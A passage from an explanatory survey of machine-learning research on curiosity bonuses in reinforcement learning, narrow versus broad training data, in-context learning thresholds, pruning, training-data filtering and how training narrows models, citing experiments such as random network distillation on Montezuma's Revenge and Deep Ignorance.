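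Random play is easy to beat, though, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents failed to beat it. Burda and colleagues suspect that the good results owe a lot to game designers putting new sights where they want players to go. The agents pursued surprise even when it didn't raise their score. In Pong, the table-tennis game, the agent's rallies kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was learning to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win. When both players were curious agents, the rallies eventually lasted so long that they broke the software running the game.

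Curiosity training on the first level of Super Mario Bros. also helped the agent explore the second level. The benefit was weaker on a level with a night-time colour scheme, where one of the two designs showed no benefit. Transfer between levels of one game is much narrower than competence in unrelated fields.

Curiosity's clearest success came in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The objection to Soares predicts this result. An agent that has never encountered the reward cannot reason about how to get it, but a crude drive can lead the agent there, and ordinary learning can then take over.

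The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. In the example with the coin, the television would be a room where the error stays at 2 however often the agent visits, so the agent would get a bonus of 1 on every visit and the coin would never become the better choice. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It arises because the agent gets a bonus for any prediction error, including errors it can't learn to reduce. As expected, the television slowed learning drastically, although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently given enough time.

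### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test for exploration became Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of chambers full of traps. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps. The other paper by Burda and colleagues, on random network distillation, tested its bonus on this and five other games with rare rewards. It compared three versions of the learner: one with no bonus, one whose bonus came from predicting the result of its actions (the dynamics bonus), and one with the new method. Their final average scores were:

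| Game | No bonus | Dynamics bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

With random network distillation, the learner scored higher than the average human in Montezuma's Revenge, which no earlier method had done without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The method also made a large difference in Venture and Private Eye, but little or none in the other three games tested.

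In Montezuma's Revenge, the dynamics bonus did worse than no bonus at all because randomness in the game had the same effect as a noisy television. The game software sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. An agent near a doorway therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it through, so it moved back and forth between two rooms, earning bonuses for its prediction errors. Random network distillation mostly avoids this problem because the target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor has nothing random to predict. Even so, once an agent using this method had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments stayed novel because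 they remained rare in the agent's experience.

The agent with the bonus also usually failed at a problem that required planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last two doors are one behind the other. To finish the level, a player must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The agent rarely did this. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not a series of coordinated choices over a long time.

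Branwen's alternative also worked on this game. In their paper on learning from a single demonstration, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen started each practice attempt from a carefully selected point in one recording of a successful run. The agent could then reach a reward by ordinary trial and error, without exploring the whole game. Several methods that learned from demonstrations matched or beat human experts, but Burda and colleagues point out that those methods benefited from the game responding identically every time. A demonstration also requires somebody who can already do the task, so it can't help find a protein or a proof that nobody has found.

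### Bonuses outside the hardest games

Montezuma's Revenge is an unusual game, and there were early signs that bonuses do not always help. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), Stadie, Levine and Abbeel tested a prediction-error bonus on 14 Atari games they had picked as particularly difficult for earlier methods. With the bonus, their agents learned faster overall but scored lower in Q*bert.

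Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) ran the fairest comparison of these bonuses in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. Earlier studies had introduced their bonuses with different learning algorithms and different amounts of training, so nobody could tell which change had produced the gain. Taïga and colleagues added each bonus to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames each time. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran them unchanged on other games. The baseline had no bonus and explored only through occasional random actions.

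In Montezuma's Revenge, random actions did poorly and the bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The highest score, about 5,000, came from an older method that estimates how often the agent has seen similar screens. However, in five of six games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as random actions, and in Gravitar random actions clearly beat them. In the easy games, the older method did worse than random actions everywhere except Seaquest. Random network distillation and another prediction-error bonus only matched random actions in the easy games.

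These results conflict with the gains in Venture and Private Eye. However, Burda and colleagues trained their agents on 1.97 billion frames, about ten times as many as Taïga and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm and left out several other techniques. A bonus tuned on one game may also have the wrong $\beta$ for another. A bonus might therefore still help in those games, but the comparison shows that adding one does not reliably improve every learner. A later version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020), closes by warning that good results on a single domain can hide a great deal.

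The comparison also shows that some of what looked like a lack of curiosity was a weakness in learning from experience the agent already had. Researchers had labelled these games hard because an older learner with random exploration scored poorly in them. Rainbow made progress in some of them with the same random exploration, perhaps because it was better at working out which earlier action had earned a reward.

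### Misleading rewards and the search for novelty

The difficulty in all these games is that reward is rare. The argument for breadth is stronger when reward is plentiful but misleading. *Abandoning Objectives* (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2011) demonstrated this with a simulated robot in a maze. A program bred the neural networks that steered the robot, keeping the better ones in each generation and altering them slightly. In one version, the better networks were those that brought the robot closer to the goal by the end of its run. But the maze had dead ends near the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. A robot in a dead end might be five metres from the goal in a straight line, while the only route to the goal first led twelve metres away. Robots that set off along that route scored worse, so the program kept breeding robots that drove into the dead end.

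The other version ignored the goal and rewarded novelty. Burda and colleagues give the usual definition of novelty, which is an outcome's distance from the most similar outcomes so far. Once many robots had finished in the dead end, another robot that finished there received almost no reward, while one that ended anywhere else received more. The search spread through the maze and reached the goal far more reliably than the goal-directed search.

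Stanley concludes from such results that ambitious tasks are nearly always deceptive in this way, because some of the stepping stones to a solution look unrelated to it. Budd and Scarfe (2026) explain his view in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, and one of their examples is YouTube, which began as a video dating site. If Stanley is right, a system that pursues only its assigned task will miss the discoveries that the task depends on, and intelligence itself requires following what is interesting for its own sake.

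The maze supports a weaker claim. Novelty there meant a new final position, which takes just two numbers to describe, and the designers chose this measure knowing that position was what mattered. A walled maze also has a limited number of places to end up, so a search that keeps finding new ones will eventually reach the goal. By contrast, a protein chain of 100 amino acids, each of 20 kinds, has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences, and a search that rewarded any new sequence would keep testing useless ones indefinitely. It would need a measure of which differences are interesting, and that takes knowledge of proteins. Successes like YouTube, which began as a dating site, also can't show how often odd detours succeed, because nobody keeps a list of the failures. Budd and Scarfe themselves hold that creativity has to respect the constraints of its domain.

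The maze experiment shows that a task-focused system may have to stop measuring progress by its final goal for a while. It does not show that the system must explore other fields, since the robot that solved the maze had explored only the maze.

### The route to a solution

Searching without a fixed goal may also affect how well a system can build on what it finds. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) compares two neural networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it over every point produces the whole image. The outputs of each neuron inside the network also form an image, so a reader can see how the network builds up the skull.

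The first network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed each visitor 15 images and produced variations on the ones the visitor found most appealing. The program could also add neurons and connections, so networks started small and grew. No visitor was trying to make a skull. The earlier pictures it descended from became symmetric early on and later resembled a face, well before any of them looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the same arrangement of neurons new random parameters and training it by gradient descent to match the finished picture.

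Inside the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears early and lasts, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves match only at the final layer, after a patchwork that looks little like a skull. Kumar and colleagues found that changing one parameter in the Picbreeder network could open and close the mouth or make the skull wink without losing the skull. In the trained network, changing one parameter smeared the image and broke the symmetry. They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation" because it stores one idea in several disconnected places and mixes up ideas that should be separate.

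The contrast matters for specialised systems because both networks do their job perfectly. A tangled interior does no harm if the job is to draw this skull, but it becomes a handicap if the job is to draw a different one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more formally that two representations can fit everything observed so far and still predict different results when somebody intervenes. A protein-design system is closer to the second job, since its users want molecules that do not exist yet.

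It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the open-ended search, because several other things differed too. Human visitors made the choices in Picbreeder, so the "curiosity" was theirs, and people like symmetrical pictures. The algorithm also started with simple networks and grew them. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same algorithm, aimed at fixed target pictures without human guidance, produced more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that the goal matters more than the algorithm, but the experiment added a goal and removed the visitors' taste at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. Kumar and colleagues also chose which parameter changes to print, though they tried to pick representative ones and published the full set.

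The comparison also involves a single picture. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might discover symmetry because it is more efficient. Broad data within the field would then fix the problem, without any search for novelty. Kumar and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got the sum with birds right. The researchers point out that a newer model might have learned one general way of adding or just covered more cases, and that its answers alone are not enough to tell which. In 2025 they found a similar gap in GPT-4o, which could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed with words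 in a sentence. This gap could have other explanations, since replacing words can make a sentence ungrammatical.

### What changes for a language model

Unlike an agent in an unfamiliar maze, a language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a vast record of what people tried, which is one of Branwen's substitutes for curiosity. Whether a curiosity bonus could still help depends on how often the model succeeds without one. If it solves a mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of including at least one success for ordinary training to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, only about one batch in 6,250 includes a success, so ordinary training rarely has anything to reinforce, as in the nine-room maze.

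The obvious bonus would reward the model for text it considers improbable, but this risks recreating the noisy-television problem, because a string of random words is always improbable and never teaches the model anything. A designer could instead give the bonus only for correct solutions that differ from earlier ones. The model would then get no bonus for gibberish and would have a reason to keep using several methods. But it would also get no bonus before its first correct solution, which is when it needs help with a very hard problem. A bonus between these extremes would have to measure whether an unfinished idea is promising. In mathematics, it might reward a lemma that a proof checker accepts, but in many other fields nobody has a reliable equivalent.

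### When a bonus helps and when it distracts

Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that curiosity helps organisms solve problems with rare or deceptive rewards because it ignores those rewards for a time. The experiments on machines fit that account. When rewards are frequent and point in the right direction, a curiosity bonus gives the learner a second, competing goal, as it did in the easy Atari games. A badly designed bonus can completely dominate the learner's behavior if the environment contains something unpredictable that cannot be learned.

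These experiments partly support both Soares and his critic. The nine-room maze shows that a built-in drive can get a learner started when its task gives it no feedback. But the drive can be temporary. A bonus based on prediction error shrinks as the agent learns, and a designer can switch it off once the agent finds rewards reliably. None of these experiments required the finished system to value novelty, and the skull-jumping agent shows what can happen when the bonus continues after it stops being useful.

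Whether to add a curiosity bonus to the protein designer depends on the laboratory's measurements. If a test measures how strongly each molecule binds, even weak candidates show how to improve, and a bonus may only divert the search from those improvements. If the test detects only molecules that work, or if the best weak binders all belong to a family that can never bind strongly, rewarding variety could help the system find a strong binder. The bonus would have to distinguish a molecule whose binding the model has not yet learned to predict from a test whose results vary each time. Otherwise, the system might spend its budget on the laboratory's least reliable instrument.

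## Experiments on training with narrow and broad data

Curiosity changes which experiences a learner collects for itself, but for most AI systems, developers choose the experiences when they assemble the training data. To build a system for a single job, a developer could train it only on examples of that job, or train it on much more and then try to remove what the job doesn't need. Researchers have tried both, often on small artificial tasks where they could control exactly what the data contained.

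### A skill that narrow data could not teach

Michaud and colleagues built their main experiment on parity, which is whether a list of ones and zeros contains an odd or an even number of ones. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 contain three ones, so their parity is odd, which the task records as 1. Changing any bit changes the answer, so knowing only three of the four bits doesn't help to predict it. This makes parity very hard to learn from examples, because a learner that has found most of the relevant bits guesses no better than one that has found none, and so gets little sign of progress.

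In the experiment, a network received 64 ordinary bits and four control bits. Each control bit corresponded to a different group of four ordinary bits, which the network had to learn to identify. When only one control bit was on, the correct answer was the parity of its group. When all four were on, the answer was the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups. Michaud and colleagues call the single-group problems atomic and the combined problem composite.

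The researchers trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four atomic problems and the 16-bit composite problem. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the composite problem, typically after no more than 200 million. They then trained networks on composite examples alone, again from 40 different random starting points, and none had learned the problem after two billion examples. Composite examples made up only a fifth of the mixed data, so the networks that succeeded had seen far fewer of them than the networks trained on nothing else.

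Michaud and colleagues think the successful networks built on parities they could already compute. The parity of 16 bits equals the parity of the four group parities, so if the groups come out as 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer for all 16 bits is 1. A network that has learned the atomic problems can already compute these four values, so it only has to learn the parity of four bits. A network trained only on composite examples must find all 16 relevant positions among 64 at once. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four.

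Results from networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) gave some support to this account, because the second layer can combine what the first has computed. These networks learned the composite problem much faster than networks with one hidden layer, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded. But even the networks with one hidden layer did better on mixed data than on composite examples alone, so the mixture must also help in some other way.

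Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is "fairly contrived" and say they don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that in many fields, such as self-driving cars, developers can train a specialised model only on data from that field.

The extra data in this experiment were also closely related to the target, since the atomic problems are its parts. The result shows that learning a skill may require broader data than the skill itself covers, but it gives no reason to think that a network would learn 16-bit parity better by also training on chess. A protein-design system might need examples of how short chains fold before it can learn anything from large enzymes. Developers who know what the parts are can supply only those. Otherwise, a very broad collection of data is a crude way to include most of them, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that this may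 be one reason general models do so well at narrow tasks.

### A specialist trained from scratch

Narrow data were enough to train Mini-Enedina, a small language model that analyses loaded shafts in machines. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained the 37.5-million-parameter model from scratch solely on 60,000 synthetic examples, each containing a problem in Portuguese, Python code for solving it and the numerical results. The problems ranged in difficulty from calculating how far a shaft bends under its load to determining whether it would eventually fail from fatigue.

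On 6,000 new problems, every answer had the required structure and passed an automated check of its numbers. The average loss on the easiest problems was about 0.07, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 93%. Leitão Filho and colleagues warn that this figure overstates the model's ability, because much of each answer is standard code and formatting that is easy to predict. At the hardest level, 15% of the answers did not stop where they should have. The model was indeed narrow, since it responded to questions about history or literature with repetitive, incoherent text.

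Mini-Enedina therefore shows that a language model can learn a technical job without reading about anything else, but not that narrow training is the best way to teach that job. Leitão Filho and colleagues did not fine-tune a general model on the same 60,000 problems for comparison, though they call this a priority for later work. No engineer assessed the answers, and the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so the model could do worse on questions as engineers actually phrase them.

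The training data also came from a conventional program that could already solve the beam equations. As with Chollet's chess programs, much of the intelligence behind the skill belonged to the designers. This method works where somebody can already produce large numbers of correct answers, which a laboratory looking for a new enzyme cannot do.

Even a narrow system needs variety within its own field. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) studied a network that wrote short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers. Given five pairs of grids, the network had to write one program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. It solved 73.5% of the standard test problems, but only 27.9% when Shin and colleagues kept the same programs and varied the grid sizes and the numbers of walls and markers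 more evenly.

Some of the failures were on very easy problems. The network solved 99% of the standard test problems whose programs were plain lists of actions, but only 16% of problems that needed a single action. Every program in its training data contained at least two actions. Shin and colleagues then retrained the same design on more varied grids, all still from Karel's small world. This raised its accuracy by 42 to 69 percentage points on twelve sets of unusual grids.

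### When variety makes a learner general

Adding variety to the training data can also change what kind of solution a network learns. A transformer can often learn a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) investigates when this works for tasks absent from training.

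Each of their tasks was a hidden list of eight weights, $w$. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight input numbers $x$ and an output

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8 + \text{noise},$$

and had to predict the output for the next set of inputs. The researchers varied how many different lists of weights appeared in training, while every list still produced endless new examples.

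A transformer could do well in training by either of two methods. It could pick, from the lists of weights used in training, the one that best fits the examples. Or it could calculate the hidden weights from the examples, using something like ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Suppose there were only one weight, and training had used only the values 1 and 3. If the true weight in a new task is 2.6, the first method will settle on 3, and more examples will strengthen that choice, while the second will get closer to 2.6 as examples are added.

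With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the learner that recalls, performing nearly perfectly on tasks from training and poorly on new ones. Their performance on new tasks improved gradually as the number of tasks grew, but the effect of additional data changed more sharply, at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more examples of the same tasks pushed the transformers towards recall and made them worse on new tasks, while above it the extra examples pushed them towards regression and made them better.

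Surprisingly, recall would still have given a slightly lower training loss above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training process favours the general solution once there are enough tasks. The threshold also depends on the network. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because a network with less room to memorise switches to the general solution with fewer tasks. When the researchers increased the number of weights in each task from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, even though the range of possible tasks grew exponentially.

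In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues had earlier found a similar change in a transformer that learned to classify images. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by mixing up the pixels with a different random formula for each task and shuffling which label went with which digit. When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them. With more, it used the labelled examples to recognise which of its training tasks it had been given, but could not handle a new one. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it began to learn new tasks from their examples.

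This ability extended to pictures the transformer had never trained on. After 99 labelled examples, the transformer correctly classified 62% of images of clothing and ordinary gradient descent 51%, where guessing among the ten kinds would get 10%. On small colour photographs, the transformer reached only 19% and gradient descent 15%. The variety that produced this general method of learning came entirely from scrambled digits, so a developer can sometimes get the benefits of broad training without collecting data from other fields.

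Later work has refined the idea of a threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in several kinds of artificial task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) puts the threshold at about 7,000 tasks in its setting and proposes that above it a transformer never starts memorising, however long it trains. Below it, the time until memorisation begins grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so a transformer trained on 6,000 tasks would take about four times as long to start memorising as one trained on 5,000. Raventós and colleagues had earlier seen transformers trained on too few tasks move towards regression at first and away from it only later, so the length of training matters as well as the data.

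Generalization also depends on how different the training tasks are from one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one (180° would include every direction). Up to about 120°, the transformers did well on directions within the training range and worse on the others. Beyond that, they did about equally well on all directions, including those opposite the centre of the range. With noisy data, the change came at about 135°.

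These angles make the transformers' achievement look larger than it is. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a range of 120° includes about 94% of them, and 135° about 99%. The transformers had to train on nearly all the possible tasks before they could handle the rest equally well. Still, the remaining tasks were least like their training, and the best possible recall method would have failed at them.

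Goddard and colleagues also found an advantage to being specialised. Given only a handful of examples, transformers trained on a narrow range of directions made better predictions within that range than ordinary least squares, the usual general method for such problems. They had less to work out from the examples because training had already narrowed down the likely answers. With plenty of examples the advantage disappeared, and the most specialised transformer did worse than ordinary least squares.

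Whether greater variety makes a learner worse at its original tasks may depend on the learner's design. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two learners with the total amount of data fixed, so more tasks means fewer examples of each. More tasks narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks for both learners, but the kernel learner became less accurate on the familiar ones. The other learner, which learns its own features, mainly improved on new tasks.

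None of these transformers became competent in unrelated domains, including those that can fit any list of eight weights. The thresholds concern generality within one family of problems. That kind of generality would be useful in a protein-design system, because its users will ask for proteins unlike those in its training data. No one can yet calculate the threshold for proteins or for language. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks in order to count them.

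### Shared training before specialising

Developers can also combine the two kinds of data by starting with a broad mixture and specialising later. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) at Apple studied when to switch. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by meaning, trained one model on all of it, made 16 copies, and continued training each copy on a single group.

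They fitted a formula that predicts a copy's loss on its own group from the number of parameters $N$, the number of shared training tokens $D$ and the number of specialised tokens $D_k$:

$$L = E_0 + E_\Delta + \frac{A}{D_k^{\alpha_1} + c\,D^{\alpha_2}} + \frac{B}{N^{\kappa}}.$$

The other symbols except $E_\Delta$ are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. The fraction with $A$ on top shows how shared training can partly replace specialised training, at a rate set mainly by $c$ and the exponents. $E_\Delta$ is an extra loss that shared training can't remove, because a model of limited size can't learn everything in the mixture. It shrinks as the model gets larger or receives more specialised data.

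A token of shared training improves all 16 future copies, while a token of specialised training improves only one. Splitting therefore starts to yield more per token when a specialised token lowers the loss on its own group more than 16 times as much as a shared token does. Larger models reach this point later. With a large budget, however, it's better to continue shared training for some time beyond it.

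For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a total of 720 billion training tokens, the formula allocated 340 billion to shared training, leaving about 24 billion for each copy. The set of specialised models scored 1.5 to 2% higher on general question-answering tests than a single model trained on the mixture for all 720 billion tokens. In experiments with fewer tokens, specialising from the start did much worse than either approach.

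The comparison does not show that a specialist needs general training first. The specialists trained from scratch had to divide the budget, so each received only a sixteenth of it, while the shared training benefited all 16. A developer who wants one specialist has no such reason to share. Seto and colleagues say that this developer should train on the target field for as long as the data last. A protein designer's developers would then turn to broader data when they ran out of good protein data, which happens early in many specialised fields. The groups were also all drawn from ordinary web text, so the specialists all needed the same grammar and common knowledge.

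In a smaller experiment, Seto and colleagues tested the effects of shared content and training time separately. They had a tiny transformer memorise two phone books, each with 80,000 random names and numbers. When the books were identical, training on both together for longer was always better. When the books shared half their entries or none, and training time was short, the best results came from spending 20 to 40% of that time on both books and then training a separate model on each. With no shared entries, the benefit probably came from learning the format of an entry and how to look up a number by name. With twice the training time, models that specialised from the start also memorised their books perfectly.

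### Pruning a general model

The remaining approach is to train a general model and remove what the job doesn't require. Pruning does this by deleting neurons or other components. If each skill had its own neurons, a developer could keep the ones for Python and delete the ones for poetry.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of parity problems, only one of which they wanted to keep. They disabled each neuron in turn to measure how much the loss on the wanted family changed, then deleted the neurons that mattered least and briefly retrained the network on that family. The unwanted skill often survived. Even when they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining could often bring back part of the other one, because the two relied on some of the same neurons. The skills were much more entangled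 in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting values.

Further training before pruning separated the skills. The researchers trained the network on the wanted family while adding a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains all the parameters attached to one neuron and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes it worthwhile to shrink a whole neuron to zero instead of making every neuron slightly weaker. Neurons that served only the unwanted family brought no benefit to set against their cost. After this treatment, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network more heavily, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

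The results were less clear in real models. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to make a smaller model for Python code, and then retrained it on Python. This took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after moderate retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least for Python. Their method apparently could not find a set of "Python neurons". *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, from the same year, assumes that such neurons can be found.

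The Cus-Prun method keeps the neurons that appear most relevant to a chosen language, field or task and deletes the others. The paper reports that most of the model's general abilities survive, so the result is more a smaller general model than a narrow one.

Michaud and colleagues showed how to make a small model that is good at Python, but they did not test whether it had become bad at everything else.

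### Filtering the training data

It may be easier to prevent a model from learning something than to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A version that passed flagged documents to a small classifier, so that harmless ones could be kept, used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

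The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it. A rival method, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of the unwanted topic, quickly stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary encyclopaedia text. That method leaves the suppressed knowledge in the model, where it can come back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time.

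Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a test case for filtering individual tokens, instead of whole documents, out of training data. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, while harming other abilities less. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. With filtering, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical ability.

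Both projects removed one field from a general model and left the rest in place. Making a narrow system this way would mean filtering out nearly everything, and the developer would again have to know which data the desired skill depends on. In the parity experiment, a filter that kept only examples of the composite problem would have removed the examples that made the problem learnable.

Filtering also leaves models able to read about an unfamiliar subject and use what they read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the unwanted material with the help of a language model, and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. The models did well, even though they had never learned the facts.

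Michaud and colleagues ask whether a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate circuits, each for its own kind of task, or a single algorithm that serves every task. If the circuits are separate, a developer should in principle be able to move the relevant ones into a small specialist that works just as well, whereas with a single algorithm an equally strong specialist may be much harder to make. The results from the filtered models suggest a mixture of the two. Knowledge of one branch of biology could be left out cleanly, but the models' ability to understand a passage about it came from the rest of their training data.

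## Measurements of how training narrows a system

Filtering a subject out of the training data keeps it out of the model. Training can also narrow a system that had the information all along, often without its developers intending it. This narrowing results from how gradient descent works, and it affects what systems perceive, how varied their answers are, and abilities unrelated to the training.

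### Why unused information drops out

Gradient descent responds only to the loss, so it does not train a network to use information that has no bearing on the loss. The network may therefore ignore information that would take no effort to use, unlike a rationally inattentive agent, which ignores information because attending to it takes more effort than it is worth.

Useful information can drop out too, if something else predicts the answer equally well. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Let $z$ be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background fills most of the picture, so its signal has strength $10z$, while the animal's shape gives a signal of only $z$. The network multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results:

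$$\text{output} = w_1 \cdot 10z + w_2 \cdot z.$$

Both weights start at zero, and the output should equal $z$. Because the background signal is ten times as strong as the shape signal, each step changes $w_1$ ten times as much as $w_2$, and the background's contribution to the output grows a hundred times as fast as the shape's. Learning stops when the output equals $z$, because the loss is then zero. At that point, the background supplies 99% of the output. For a cow on a beach, the output is about −0.98, so the model classifies the cow as a camel.

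*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a "shortcut" if it works on the usual test pictures but fails when conditions change. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the outline of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. People went by the shape and saw a cat, while networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to go by the texture. The researchers then repainted the training photographs in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the answer. Networks trained on the repainted pictures relied much more on shape. The networks had been capable of using shape from the start, but texture was usually enough to classify the original photographs.

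The same thing could happen to the protein designer. If one laboratory had tested most of the strong binders in its training data, the system might learn to recognise that laboratory's habits and score well without learning much about binding.

Ignoring most of the input can also make a system more reliable, as long as it still selects the parts it needs. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent to play a car-racing game. The agent divided each screen into 529 overlapping patches, ranked them, and passed only the positions of the top ten to the part that steered. It learned to pick patches along the edges of the road. It kept driving well when the researchers changed the colours or added bars at the sides of the screen, while agents that used the whole picture drove worse. But when the researchers replaced the grass with random noise, the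 agent picked patches of noise and lost the road.

### How reinforcement learning makes answers less varied

When a language model practises mathematics by reinforcement learning, its solutions become more alike over time. Researchers track this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.056. The exponential $e^H$ gives an effective number of choices, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second.

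In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Entropy, averaged over all tokens in the models' answers, dropped steeply at first and then kept falling towards zero, while scores rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores happened in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures had passed 90%.

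The relationship between the two was so regular that a formula with only two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, described it:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

$R$ is the model's score on problems held out to check progress. With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, a model with two effective choices per token would score 0.3. As the number of choices fell to one, the score would rise to a maximum of 0.5, because entropy would then be zero and couldn't fall further. The constants set this ceiling at $b - a$. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and predicted the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve, which suggests that the ceiling depends on the model and the data.

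Cui and colleagues also derived why entropy falls. In a simplified model of training, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a\mid s),\; \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big).$$

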